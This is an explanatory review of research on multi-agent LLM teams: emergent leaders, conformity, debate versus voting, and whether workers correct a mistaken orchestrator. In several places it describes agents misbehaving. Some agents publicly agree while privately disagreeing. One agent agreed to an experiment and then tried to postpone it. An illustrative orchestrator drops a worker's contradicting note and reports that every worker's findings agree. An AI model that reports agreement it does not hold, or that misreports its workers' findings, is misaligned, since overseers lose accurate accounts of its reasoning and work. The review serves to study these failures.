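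The length of a run seems to matter less than whether agents expect to last equally long. Agent 2 took charge after about an hour and a half, so leadership doesn't need days to develop. All the agents in a forum team had the same twelve hours, but agents on the message board had very different budgets, which gave the founder a reason to hand over to its successor and recruiters a reason to approach agents that were about to finish.

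The model may matter too. One OpenAI researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the company had trained the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. Such training might make agents readily give assignments or treat a peer's assignment as an instruction. The Qwen agents may have had less of it. They were also told in the forum's note that they were working independently, which could have discouraged them from directing one another.

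Hundreds of runs provide fairly strong evidence that leaders are rare in forum teams, though only for one model. The evidence about how a leader behaves is much weaker, because Wang and colleagues read only one of their five cases in full, and the message board evidence comes from a single incident in which almost all the agents shared a model and many shared a goal. A better test would give copies of one model the same task in groups of 5, 50 and 500, with equal budgets in some groups and unequal ones in others. If coordinators appeared mainly in the groups with unequal budgets, that would suggest that agents follow those that will be around longest, whether or not they are the most competent.

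## Whether an agent that gives way has changed its judgment

An agent can go along with others while its own reasoning still disagrees with them. On the message board, KAM1196A agreed to a sacrificial experiment because it thought it should obey the group, then tried to postpone the experiment. Whether an agent has changed its judgment matters because one that only reports agreement still holds information the group could use. Suppose two agents give up a correct answer to join a mistaken third. If they are only going along, someone could recover the correct answer by asking them again in private, but if the third agent has persuaded them, nobody in the group would now give that answer.

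The four views lead to different expectations about whether an agent that gives way has changed its judgment. If agents defer to titles because their prompts tell them to, they should keep their own judgment and report the title holder's. If stronger models win by arguing better, their partners should be persuaded. Agents that compromise to accommodate everyone would probably still prefer their first answers. An early or firm speaker could change what others think or only what they write.

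A model works out its answer from scratch each time it runs, so its "judgment" can only mean the answer it would give if its context contained no pressure to agree.

### Rival explanations of a changed answer

When an agent switches to a peer's answer, there are at least four possible explanations, and each predicts something different:

- The peer's reasons persuaded it. Without them, it would have kept its answer.
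- The number of peers moved it. It would have switched after seeing their bare answers, and more readily if more of them agreed.
- The prompt told it to agree. It would return to its own answer once the instruction was gone.
- It would have changed its answer on a second try anyway, with no peers involved.

An agent that adopts the majority's answer may have changed its judgment because it takes, say, five matching answers as good evidence. Or it may be repeating the answer only to fit in, as some students in Asch's conformity experiments did.

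### How many changes need a peer

Hao and colleagues used the three conditions described earlier to sort changes by what it took to produce them. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro. The researchers analyzed 1,040 questions on which the copies disagreed, giving 5,200 agent-question pairs.

| What it took to change the answer | Cases | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong |
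|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking again, with no peers | 1,923 (37.0%) | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Peers' bare answers | 960 (18.5%) | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Peers' answers and reasoning | 487 (9.4%) | 166 | 146 | 175 |

In another 1,687 cases the answer never changed, and the remaining 143 mostly involved answers that no peer had given. The largest group of changes therefore did not require peers. The 487 changes that required reasoning come closest to persuasion, and they created slightly more errors than they corrected, though the difference could be due to chance.

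Even among the 960 changes attributed to bare answers, many may be due to chance. In 581 cases (calculated from the researchers' counts), the agent changed its answer when simply asked again but kept it after seeing its peers' answers. Either seeing those answers made these agents less likely to change their own, or small differences in wording can tip an uncertain model either way. If the wording is responsible, it could also explain about half of the 1,094 changes that occurred when agents saw bare answers but not when they were simply asked again.

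The size of the second-try effect depends on the model and the wording, so no single figure can serve as the baseline for every experiment. On the same benchmark, the effect ranged from 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74% for Qwen3-Plus. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider.

To see whether reasons matter, Hao and colleagues kept a peer's wrong answer fixed and changed what came with it:

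| What the peer offered | GPT-4o adopted it | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong answer alone | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| A claim that the answer was correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| Generic text that didn't address the question | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| A plausible wrong argument | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

The researchers chose questions on which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead, so these rates are higher than they would be in an ordinary debate. The plausible argument was more persuasive than generic text for every model, which suggests that the content mattered, although the argument was also longer. Generic text was more persuasive than the bare claim only for GPT-4o, so the persuasive effect that Zhao and colleagues found for filler evidently does not extend to every model.

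### Numbers and repetition

GPT-4o's accuracy also depended strongly on how many peers were right. When Hao and colleagues gave it four invented peers, its accuracy was 5.6% with none of them correct, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. But a larger majority doesn't always have more effect. Ni and Zou (2026) found in *Silent Dissent* that Gemma-4-E4B gave in to three scripted peers in 25% of cases but to five in only 8%.

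Some of this influence needs no peers, because a prompt that reports six peers' answers also repeats one answer six times. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, separated the two by inserting the line "The answer is B" with nobody's name on it. They tested six small open-weight models and counted how often a correct answer became wrong:

| What the model saw before answering again | Correct answers lost |
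|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six wrong assertions with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same assertions from "Person 1" to "Person 6" | 57.4% |
| The same assertions from a panel of experts | 79.4% |

In a smaller test with two of the models, one unattributed assertion overturned 91.6% of correct answers, while one named speaker overturned 51.3%. With six assertions, the figures were 74.7% and 62.7%.

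The model could read a bare line as a correction from the user and so still be deferring to the user. But the same answer also overturned 80.4% of correct answers when it was presented as part of a retrieved reference. In another test, describing the lines as an unrelated random string cut the rate from 97% to 52%. Hu and Qu suggest that models treat the repeated assertion as evidence, even though repeating a claim adds none. The models they tested could not reason before answering, which may have made the effect larger.

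When these models switched, they gave the new, wrong answer an average probability of 0.92. That figure measures only how likely the models were to output the answer, so it doesn't show that they had been persuaded. An agent following an order to say "B" would also give "B" a high probability.

### Asking agents in private

The obvious way to find out what an agent thinks is to ask it in private. In YS's policy discussions, every agent first gave its honest opinion privately. Most opponents of the policy then stayed neutral or supported it in public. After YS removed the instruction to fit in and the claim that most people supported the policy, 52% to 92% of them still did so, depending on the model.

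This shows a gap between private and public statements, but it doesn't show that the opponents kept their judgment. YS collected private opinions before the discussion, not after it, and had written those opinions into the agents' prompts.

In *Phantom Consensus* (Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues, 2026), agents in groups of four each decided alone whether to proceed with a case, block it or send it for review, on matters such as hiring and workplace safety. They then decided again after reading comments that hinted that the group preferred a wrong option. Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy fell from 77.0% to 29.2%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash's fell from 77.6% to 61.2%. Agents also misjudged one another's private decisions. In 77% of cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash was wrong about what most of the others had decided.

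When the researchers showed each agent the others' private decisions, accuracy returned to 77.1% for Qwen and 78.2% for Gemini, so the group's first answers still contained the information it needed. This recovery doesn't show that the agents had kept their own judgment, because the private decisions were mostly correct and an agent could recover just by following them. Asking each agent again without the comments or the others' decisions wouldn't show whether they had, either, since a model that starts fresh tends to repeat its first answer whether or not the comments had persuaded it.

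### Reading a premise the agent never states

Ni and Zou read agents' activations to try to avoid relying on what the agents say. A language model processes text through a stack of layers. For each word or piece of a word, every layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer builds on. The last layer's numbers determine what the model writes. Researchers can translate the numbers in a middle layer into a ranked list of words that the model is poised to write. Ni and Zou did this with the Jacobian lens, a method that estimates how changes in a layer's numbers usually affect the output.

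Ni and Zou first tried to read an agent's multiple-choice answer, as a letter, from its activations. To check the method, they had a coordinator tell agents which letter to report, whatever the agents themselves thought. An agent's own letter should still have shown up in its activations, but it ranked first in none of 1,000 cases. The method missed disagreement that was known to exist, so it could not show whether other agents had been persuaded. Ni and Zou then looked for a premise instead.

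Each question took two steps to answer. To complete "the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located", a model has to get from the church to Spain and from Spain to Madrid. The agent first answered alone, and then scripted peers unanimously gave a wrong answer, such as Rome. Nobody mentioned Spain, so if "Spain" still ranked high in the agent's activations as it began to write "Rome", the agent was still working out the premise of its original answer.

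The score below is the share of readings in which the premise ranked among the top 100 entries of a vocabulary of at least 128,000, minus the same share for an unrelated place or university. A score of 0 means no detectable trace of the premise. Ni and Zou also repeated the test with the agent's earlier answer hidden, so the agent could not infer "Spain" from "Madrid".

| Model | Gave in | Premise score after giving in | Gave in, earlier answer hidden | Premise score, earlier answer hidden |
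|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

When their earlier answer was hidden, all four models still showed the premise after giving in. Hiding it also made three of them give in more often, especially Qwen3.5-4B. Laustsen and colleagues likewise found that one of their models was much easier to sway when it couldn't see its earlier answer.

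An agent's activations can contain a premise that the agent doesn't hold as a belief. An agent might think of Spain only because it has read the question, and a confused agent could accept that Spain's capital is Rome. To test whether the premise could still affect the answer, Ni and Zou strengthened it in the activations. At the most effective strength, this brought back the original answer in 41% of tests with Qwen3.5-4B, compared with 8% when they strengthened an unrelated premise. The figures for Qwen3.6-27B were 19% and 9%, and the method had no effect on Gemma or Llama. The evidence that agents kept a usable judgment is therefore reasonably good for the small Qwen3.5-4B and weaker for the other models.

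A low score is even weaker evidence about an agent's judgment. When the coordinator dictated the answer, the premise score fell to between 0.00 and 0.04 in three of the models, although nobody had tried to persuade them. An agent that has been told what to say may not work out its own answer. The method was also limited to simple facts that the models knew, and the scores depended on the cutoff. When only the top ten entries were counted, the score was 0.12 for Qwen3.5-4B and zero for the others.

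The readout didn't help groups decide, either. In free debates among copies of each model, Ni and Zou compared the most common stated answer with the most common answer read from activations. After one round of discussion, the first was right 71% to 81% of the time and the second 69% to 79%. Even if agents keep information they don't report, nobody has yet shown that reading their activations is a good way to recover it.

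### Comparing debate with solo reflection

A debate gives each agent several more turns, and those extra turns could change its answer by themselves. *Who Convinced Whom?* therefore compares debate with solo reflection, in which agents answer the same questions for the same number of rounds but see only their own previous answers. This provides a baseline for the earlier finding that agents can switch before writing any reasoning. The table gives the share of changed answers that were already in place at that point:

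| Model | Debate | Solo reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.4% | 35.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% |

After reading their peers' responses, agents more often settled on their new answer before writing an explanation for it, so the explanation can't serve as evidence that they were persuaded.

An agent that gives way to a peer may have been persuaded by the peer's reasons. In one study, researchers removed either the answer or the reasoning from peers' messages and measured how far the remaining part shifted the agent toward the peer's answer. Reasoning accounted for 69% of the combined effect in Qwen and 60% in Gemma. But all three models in the study also gave the same text more weight when the prompt presented it as their own earlier message instead of a peer's.

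To trace how a peer's message influences a model, the researchers blocked attention, the mechanism that lets the model draw directly on earlier text as it processes later words. Blocking all later attention to the peer's message removed all of its measured influence in Llama and Gemma, but only 80% in Qwen. The remaining 20% probably persists because most of Qwen's layers carry forward a running summary of the text instead of using attention.

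Another test located where models pick up information about a peer. An agent read that its peer had a poor track record, and the researchers replaced the agent's activations for those words with activations from a description of a strong record. By layer 12 of 32, the replacement had only 3% of its full effect in Llama, so the model had already passed nearly all of the information on to later words. In Qwen, the replacement still had 24% of its effect. These experiments help to show where influence happens, but they can't separate persuasion from compliance, because an agent has to read the message in both cases.

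### Debate compared with voting

If agents persuade one another with good reasons, a debate should do better than a vote on their first answers. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, compared the two using five copies of a model and seven benchmarks. The table gives the average accuracy, with the best of nine versions of debate:

| Model | One agent | Best debate | Vote on first answers |
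|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

Voting alone improves on a single agent by more than debate does. For Qwen, though, voting's lead over debate comes entirely from arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and the best debate 76%. On the other six benchmarks, the two are practically equal, at 73.2% and 73.4%.

Choi, Zhu and Li explain the result with a model in which each agent keeps a tally for every answer and adds one whenever a peer gives that answer. Suppose an agent's tally is six for the right answer and four for a wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 60%. It then hears from a peer that is also right 60% of the time. If the peer is right, the belief rises to 7/11, or 63.6%. If the peer is wrong, it falls to 6/11, or 54.5%. The average is 0.6 × 63.6% + 0.4 × 54.5%, which is 60% again. Individual agents gain or lose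 confidence, but the expected belief stays the same, which makes the process a martingale.

This model leaves out persuasion by reasons, since a correct answer adds as much to the tally as a wrong one. If agents found correct arguments more convincing, their average belief in the correct answer would rise. Hao and colleagues found some sign of this. After adjusting for how many peers supported each answer, they found that agents were about eight percentage points more likely to adopt a correction when one was available than to adopt an error. But the majority vote was no more accurate after agents read one another's reasoning than after they reflected alone. It was right 77.35% of the time in both cases, and reading one another's reasoning used 57% more tokens.

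In *Who Convinced Whom?*, debate improved on the first vote by about one point in two models and by an uncertain half point in the third. It also raised the share of questions on which all three agents gave the same wrong answer by 3 to 7 points compared with solo reflection. The researchers measure the agents' independence as an effective number of voters, 3/(1 + 2ρ), where ρ is the correlation between agents in being right or wrong. Three agents count as three voters if ρ is 0 and as one if ρ is 1. On questions where the agents initially disagreed, there were 1.02 to 1.07 effective voters after twelve rounds of debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after solo reflection.

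The best decision procedure may depend on the task. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) reports that voting improved results by 13.2% on reasoning tasks, while requiring consensus improved results by 2.8% on knowledge tasks. A small gain from debate doesn't mean that agents were only pretending to agree, because good and bad arguments may persuade them about equally often.

### What a count of changed answers can show

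In an earlier benchmark study, *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, Weng, Chen and Wang (2025) had 11 models answer reasoning questions alone and then after six scripted peers. They defined the conformity rate as the share of originally correct answers that became wrong. When the peers all gave a wrong answer, this rate ranged from 9% for Llama 3.1 70B to 95% for Qwen2 7B.

The lower rates are hard to interpret without a test that asks the model again without showing it its peers' answers, since some of its answers might have changed anyway. Qwen2 7B clearly did follow its peers, because it also adopted their correct answer in 99% of the cases where it had been wrong on its own. Switching to the peers' answer both when it is right and when it is wrong is much better evidence of influence than switching only to wrong answers.

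Agents abandoned correct answers most often when their peers had been wrong in several earlier rounds but were right in the last one. In this setting, the largest models from five series abandoned an average of 47% of their originally correct answers, compared with 24% when the peers simply gave a wrong answer. Weng and colleagues attribute this to learned distrust. Whatever the cause, these agents were moving away from their peers' current answer rather than deferring to it.

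With a suitable baseline, a count of changes toward a peer can show that the peer had influence and whether it helped or did harm. Barkett's comparison of two copies of a model has such a baseline, since subtracting one deference rate from the other cancels out changes that both copies would make on a second try. But the count can't show whether an agent was persuaded. It can also miss deference that produces no change, since an agent may keep a wrong answer because its peers repeat it, when it would have corrected that answer alone.

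## Whether other agents correct a leader that is wrong

An agent that disagrees with its leader can help the team only if it says so and the leader changes its decision. This matters most in teams with an orchestrator, because an orchestrator's mistakes affect every other agent's work. Good evidence shows that orchestrators catch some of their workers' errors, but there is much less evidence on whether workers catch an orchestrator's errors.

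### How a mistaken plan survives

Suppose a shop asks a team of agents why complaints rose in May. The real cause is a fault that charged customers twice, but the orchestrator assumes that a new delivery firm is to blame. The mistake can survive five steps:

1. The orchestrator builds its plan around the delivery firm. A second agent could stop the error here by comparing the plan with the shop's question before anyone starts work.
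2. The orchestrator sends four workers briefs that mention deliveries and leave out the original question. If every brief included the question, a worker could notice that nobody was looking at other causes.
3. The workers build on the premise. One collects complaints about late parcels, another calculates the firm's delays, a third compares rival firms and a fourth drafts a letter ending the contract. Any of them could ask why the delivery firm is the suspect, if its instructions leave room for that.
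4. The reports describe plenty of late parcels, which seems to confirm the plan. But the first worker searched only for complaints about parcels, so it would have found some in any month. Counting complaints of every kind could have shown that the plan was wrong.
5. The first worker mentions that most of the complaints it skipped were about double charges. The orchestrator leaves this out and writes that all four reports point to deliveries. A summary that had to list objections, or a reviewer who read the reports themselves, could still catch the error.

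Some published designs include safeguards that could help catch a leader's mistakes. In *PublicAgent* (2025), the orchestrator keeps the user's original query alongside its own reworded version and evaluates the output of each stage. *SHIELDA* (2025) recommends checkpoints after critical subtasks and a way to undo steps that fail. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) describes workers attaching their evidence to a shared record, which would let a later agent check the evidence instead of relying on a summary. None of these safeguards guarantees that any agent will question the plan. If the orchestrator does the checking itself, it may only confirm that each stage followed the orchestrator's mistaken premise.

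### A simple model of correction

Several workers may offer less protection than expected. In an illustrative case, each of four workers notices the error with probability 0.2, and if at least one of them reports it, the orchestrator accepts the correction with probability 0.5.

If each of the four workers independently has a 20% chance of noticing the error, the chance that all four miss it is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. At least one notices in the other 59% of cases, and the orchestrator accepts the correction in half of those, so the error remains about 70% of the time. If the workers all notice or all miss it together, someone notices only 20% of the time, and with the same acceptance rate the error remains 90% of the time.

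The next table shows how often the error survives if one of the assumptions changes:

| Change | Workers notice independently | All notice or all miss it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 90% |
| Eight workers instead of four | 58% | 90% |
| Each worker notices with probability 0.4 | 56% | 80% |
| The orchestrator accepts every correction | 41% | 80% |

Extra workers help only if they notice different things. Even then, they can't bring the survival rate below 50%, because the orchestrator rejects half of all corrections. Making the orchestrator more receptive helps more in this example. But an orchestrator that accepts every objection will also abandon good plans when a worker is mistaken, which the model doesn't include.

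Real teams may be closer to the second column. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) uses the term "false independence" for reviewers that share a model and its blind spots. Using different models wouldn't completely solve this, because the briefs can also lead workers to make the same mistakes. If none of the briefs includes the original question, no worker can compare the plan with it.

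### Failures in recorded runs

In 2025, Cemri and colleagues published a widely used classification of such failures, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), it draws on 1,642 recorded runs from seven frameworks and has 14 types of failure. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) describes its three categories as problems with system design, coordination between agents and verification.

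*LumiMAS* (2025) lists withholding information, ignoring another agent's input and drifting from the task among coordination failures. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) also includes failing to ask for clarification. Its examples of verification failures are stopping too early, checking incompletely and approving a wrong result. It attributes 32.3% of failures to coordination and 23.5% to verification.

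Several of these types appear in the complaints example. A worker that never questions its brief fails to ask for clarification, and an orchestrator that drops the note about double charges ignores another agent's input. But the types apply to both leaders and workers, so the percentages don't measure how often a team failed because nobody corrected its leader.

Removing the leader doesn't ensure that a team will correct its mistakes. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting team that worked in sequence, where later agents gave a confident probability without checking whether earlier ones had found substantial evidence. In another team, whose members criticized one another's forecasts, pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view. *ToMAS* (2026) notes that agents often fail to combine what each of them knows even when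 they receive one another's messages.

A leader can also prevent correction by not asking the agents that have the relevant facts, or by not waiting for their answers. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes a case of each from a legal task about conflicting estimates of market share. One lead contacted none of its three specialists, then listed an expert report and a data file as materials that nobody had provided, although two of the specialists had them. Another lead contacted the specialist with the expert report, but filed its memorandum before receiving that specialist's assessment. The first case scored 0.75 and the second 0.95, so filing early apparently did little harm.

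A team that notices a problem can still fail if its leader can't respond to it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces errors through 95 failed runs and finds a median of five recorded steps between the original error and its first visible symptom. In one of the systems, Magentic-One, an orchestrator keeps a ledger of progress. The ledger flagged repeated loops, which helps to explain why agents detected an error in 41% of that system's runs. Detection did not lead to an effective response, however, and in 90% of Magentic-One's runs the team already had evidence that contradicted the error and did not use it.

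The 90% figure covers only failed runs, so it doesn't measure how often teams overlook such evidence in general. It does suggest that many of these teams had the information they needed to find the error. In the complaints example, the note about double charges would be such evidence.

### Planting an error on purpose

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) planted factual errors in teams of agents, which let them compare the harm from errors that started in different places. The teams answered questions that require facts from several documents, and the error was either in the input that all the agents shared or in a single agent's input. The researchers tested six ways of organizing a team with three Qwen models.

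An error in the shared input lowered accuracy by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, while an error given to one agent lowered it by only about 2 to 4 points. The largest model was the most accurate without planted errors, but its teams still lost 21 to 33 points when the error was in the shared input.

An orchestrator's mistaken brief resembles the shared error because it reaches every worker, whereas a worker's mistake usually starts in one place. But when Yu and colleagues corrupted the shared input, no agent received a clean copy to check it against. Workers who have both the orchestrator's brief and the original question can compare the two, so a mistaken brief might do less damage than the 16 to 27 points in that experiment.

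In *From Spark to Fire* (2026), researchers put a false statement in the instructions of the agent that receives the task first. In workflows arranged as a chain, other agents adopted it one after another. The researchers assume in their model that each additional colleague who has adopted an error raises the chance that an agent will adopt it too. For example, if each such colleague independently had a 30% chance of convincing an agent, three would have a 66% chance (1 − 0.7³). Workers who read one another's reports could reinforce a leader's premise this way, even though all the reports came from the same mistaken plan.

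A direct test would plant the same error in a lead agent's plan and in a worker's report, then measure how often other agents objected and whether the plan changed. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes an experiment with some of these elements, in which three agents prepare a travel plan. The planner's data covers only part of the trip, although its instructions give the correct length, and the booking agent has the wrong destination.

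The two errors differ in type as well as in which agent makes them. The planner has the right trip length in its own instructions and could correct itself, while the booking agent has instructions to use the wrong city. A difference in the number of objections could therefore come from the type of error rather than the planner's position.

The paper's title describes another difficulty, which is distinguishing an agent that repeats an error from one that reports it. If an adviser writes that the booking agent has chosen the wrong city, an automatic judge may count the mention of that city as the adviser's own error. Any study of correction has to make this distinction, and a monitoring system that failed to make it could flag the one agent that had noticed the problem.

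Yu and colleagues measured how much harm errors did, but not how often agents pointed them out. They also showed that the source of a problem can be hard to find. When they disabled one agent, picking the agent whose behavior had changed most identified the disabled agent 43% of the time, while a method that allowed for problems inherited from earlier agents identified it 77% of the time. An orchestrator that blames the worker with the worst report may therefore miss a fault in its own instructions.

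### What central checking achieves

The best-known measurements of how error varies with team structure are in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025). It tested OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web research and software repair. Every structure had the same tools, task prompts and total computing budget.

| Structure | Error amplification | Average success |
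|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.0 | 46.6% |
| Separate agents, outputs simply joined together | 17.2 | 37.0% |
| Peers that debate | 7.8 | 47.7% |
| Orchestrator, with some messages between workers | 5.1 | 45.2% |
| Orchestrator, no messages between workers | 4.4 | 46.3% |

The amplification figure of 17.2 for separate agents is an estimate of how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in each run's record. It is not a ratio of failure rates, because a single agent already failed 53.4% of the time and no team could fail even twice as often. Kim and colleagues also compare failure rates directly and give ratios of about 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates in the table imply smaller differences, with a ratio of 1.18 for separate agents and between 0.98 and 1.03 for the other teams.

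Lower amplification did not clearly make teams more successful. When Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of coordination, such as efficiency, amplification had no significant effect on success (p = 0.66). Debating peers had a higher amplification figure than teams with an orchestrator but did slightly better on average. The amplification figure of 17.2 comes from a deliberately weak design in which nothing compared the agents' answers or took a vote.

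Review by an orchestrator or peers reduced factual errors by an average of 22.7% compared with a single agent, and by 31.4% in financial analysis, where numerical answers are easier to verify. Omissions were least common with an orchestrator. Agents left out necessary earlier information in 8.3% of cases with an orchestrator, 11.2% with peer debate, and 15.8% to 25.2% with a single agent.

All this concerns an orchestrator that reviews its workers. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a theorem about the same situation. The theorem assumes that workers make errors independently and that one uncaught error makes the result wrong. Suppose four workers each make an error 10% of the time. Without checks, the result is wrong 34% of the time (1 − 0.9⁴). If the orchestrator catches three quarters of the errors, this falls to about 10% (1 − 0.975⁴).

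When workers follow the same mistaken plan, their errors are not independent. Four workers given the same wrong premise may return reports that agree, and an orchestrator that looks for inconsistencies would then find none.

Kim and colleagues also tested teams that mixed stronger and weaker models from the same company on web research. In all three model families, teams with a weak orchestrator and strong workers did better than teams with a strong orchestrator and weak workers. Claude teams with a weak orchestrator and strong workers succeeded 42% of the time, compared with 32% when every agent used the stronger model. The strong workers may have corrected the orchestrator, or they may have searched well enough to succeed despite its poor direction.

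### A managed team compared with a flat one

Wang and colleagues studied forum teams without a manager, and also tested a version in which one of the ten agents planned and assigned the work. The other nine reported to it and could not see one another. On all three tasks they compared, the managed teams did worse than the teams without a manager and worse than the same number of agents working alone.

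The gap was large on Borden Source Inversion, the groundwater task. The best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, while the average flat team scored 76.5. Comparing the best result from 100 agents in each arrangement makes the difference clearer (scores on this task can exceed 100):

| How the 100 agents worked | Best score |
|---|---|
| Ten managed teams of ten | 68.4 |
| Alone | 89.3 |
| Ten flat teams of ten | 109.0 |

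Only the nine workers' solutions counted in a managed team, but this explains little of the gap. If solo scores were normally distributed with the spread that Wang and colleagues measured, the best of nine attempts would on average score only about one point below the best of ten.

Wang and colleagues blame waiting and lost information. Workers had to wait for the orchestrator, and one worker's discovery could reach another only if the orchestrator passed it on. The instructions made the waiting worse by telling idle workers not to start anything of their own. A leader doesn't have to work this way, since the emergent leader in one of the forum runs directed teammates who could still read one another's posts.

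A wrong plan would be a different problem from these two, and the managed teams had some protection against it. Every worker received the full task as well as its assignment, and a scoring program showed whether a solution was improving. The orchestrator was also instructed to treat its workers as separate attempts at different ideas, so one bad idea would not necessarily have misled them all. The experiment is therefore evidence that a manager can slow a team down even when the manager's plans are sound, but it provides little evidence about whether workers would correct a bad plan.

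### Where a leader helps

A leader can help more when a task divides into separate parts. In the financial analysis tasks that Kim and colleagues used, one worker could study regulatory news, another company filings and a third the effects on operations, while the orchestrator combined their findings. Teams with an orchestrator succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 34.9% for a single agent. Teams of peers that debated reached 60.9%, so most of the gain came from having several agents, and the leader added about two points.

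Planning tasks in Minecraft had the opposite result. An orchestrator reduced success from 56.8% to 28.2%, and peer debate reduced it to 33.2%. In one example, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted a wall in three turns. An orchestrator assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could already see the inventory. This was a poor plan, and a worker could have helped by pointing out that its job was unnecessary.

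*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) uses Amdahl's law from computing to explain why dividing work matters. If a share p of a task can run in parallel on s agents, the greatest possible speedup is 1/((1 − p) + p/s). Five agents can finish at most 3.6 times as fast as one when 90% of the work is parallel, but only 1.7 times as fast when half of it is. In the paper's coding tasks with work assigned in advance, teams gained most from extra agents when the subtasks were independent, although the gains generally stayed below this limit.

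They also predict that central control will reduce conflicts, such as two agents overwriting the same file, but make a team more vulnerable to delays. The waiting in Wang and colleagues' managed teams fits the prediction about delays, although in those teams the orchestrator caused the delay.

A coordinator can also reduce duplicate work. *Organizational Learning in Materials Discovery Campaigns* (2026) reports that teams with a coordinator repeated fewer of their choices than flat teams in a simulated search for materials. Their share of distinct choices was 1.8, 11.7 and 2.8 percentage points higher on three sets of materials. Coordinated teams still repeated most of their choices, and having a coordinator may not explain the whole difference. The coordinator chose in an assigned order, while the members of flat teams all chose at once, and it always had the same database to guide it.

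Relying on a leader is also safer when someone can check the team's output against the original goal. Scoring a team on how well it locates the hidden source of groundwater contamination does this, because a mistaken plan leads to a poor score. In the complaints example, a check could confirm every figure about late parcels, and the shop would still end its contract with the wrong firm.

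## Whether deference can be made to follow competence

To follow its most competent member, a group needs a signal of who is likely to be right, a voting rule or agents that act on it, and protection against agents that fake it. Pappu and colleagues told some teams who their expert was, but those teams often made poor use of the information. Agents that defer to a false title are acting on a signal that carries no information about competence.

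Telling agents to care about accuracy isn't enough. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) describes a prompt that rewarded correct answers over agreement, and agents did not appear to abandon fewer correct answers because of it. Other remedies change what agents see or how the group counts their answers:

| Remedy | Signal of competence | Who acts on it | Protection against faking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide who wrote each message | None | Nobody | Removes false titles and names |
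| Rank agents by past behavior | The ranking | The agents | Depends on who controls the record |
| Let a program overrule majorities | How each side argued | The program | Weak |
| State confidence | The confidence score | The agents or a voting rule | Weak |
| Collect first answers independently | None | Nobody | Stops early speakers shaping others' first answers |
| Weight votes by accuracy | Measured accuracy | The voting rule | Ignores tone and titles |

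### Hiding who wrote each answer

In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) hid from agents which answer was their own. An ordinary debate prompt shows an agent its own latest opinion, followed by its peer's. The anonymized version lists both as opinions from agents, in random order.

The researchers looked at cases where an agent and its peer disagreed. They measured how often the agent then adopted the peer's answer, and subtracted how often it repeated its own. If both run on the same model, neither should be right more often, so without labels this gap should average about zero. The identity bias coefficient is the gap with labels minus the gap without them. These are the results on medical questions:

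| Model | Gap with labels | Gap without labels | Identity bias coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.608 | 0.024 | 0.584 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.435 | 0.027 | 0.408 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.151 | −0.157 | 0.307 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.236 | 0.036 | 0.200 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.082 | −0.067 | −0.015 |

Agents usually gave an answer extra weight because it came from a peer, with a positive coefficient in 18 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark. *Who Convinced Whom?* found that agents instead preferred text labeled as their own. Llama 3.1 8B was in both studies, so the direction of the preference probably depends on the prompt.

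Hiding the labels helped agents keep correct answers. With Qwen2.5 32B on the medical questions, agents dropped a right answer after seeing a wrong one 64.3% less often, and corrected a wrong answer after seeing a right one only 14.9% less often. Yet debate accuracy stayed about the same. Choi, Zhu and Li argue that this is to be expected, because removing labels gives agents no new evidence about which answer is right.

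Anonymity could also hide a real expert. To test this, the researchers gave one agent the role of a doctor and another the role of a general assistant. Agents followed each of them a third less often when the labels were hidden. But both were about 80% accurate alone, so the doctor had no greater expertise for anonymity to hide. The standard prompt printed in the paper doesn't show peers' roles either, so agents may never have known which peer was the doctor. The percentages could also have come from as few as 23 and 14 cases.

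### Giving agents a ranking of their peers

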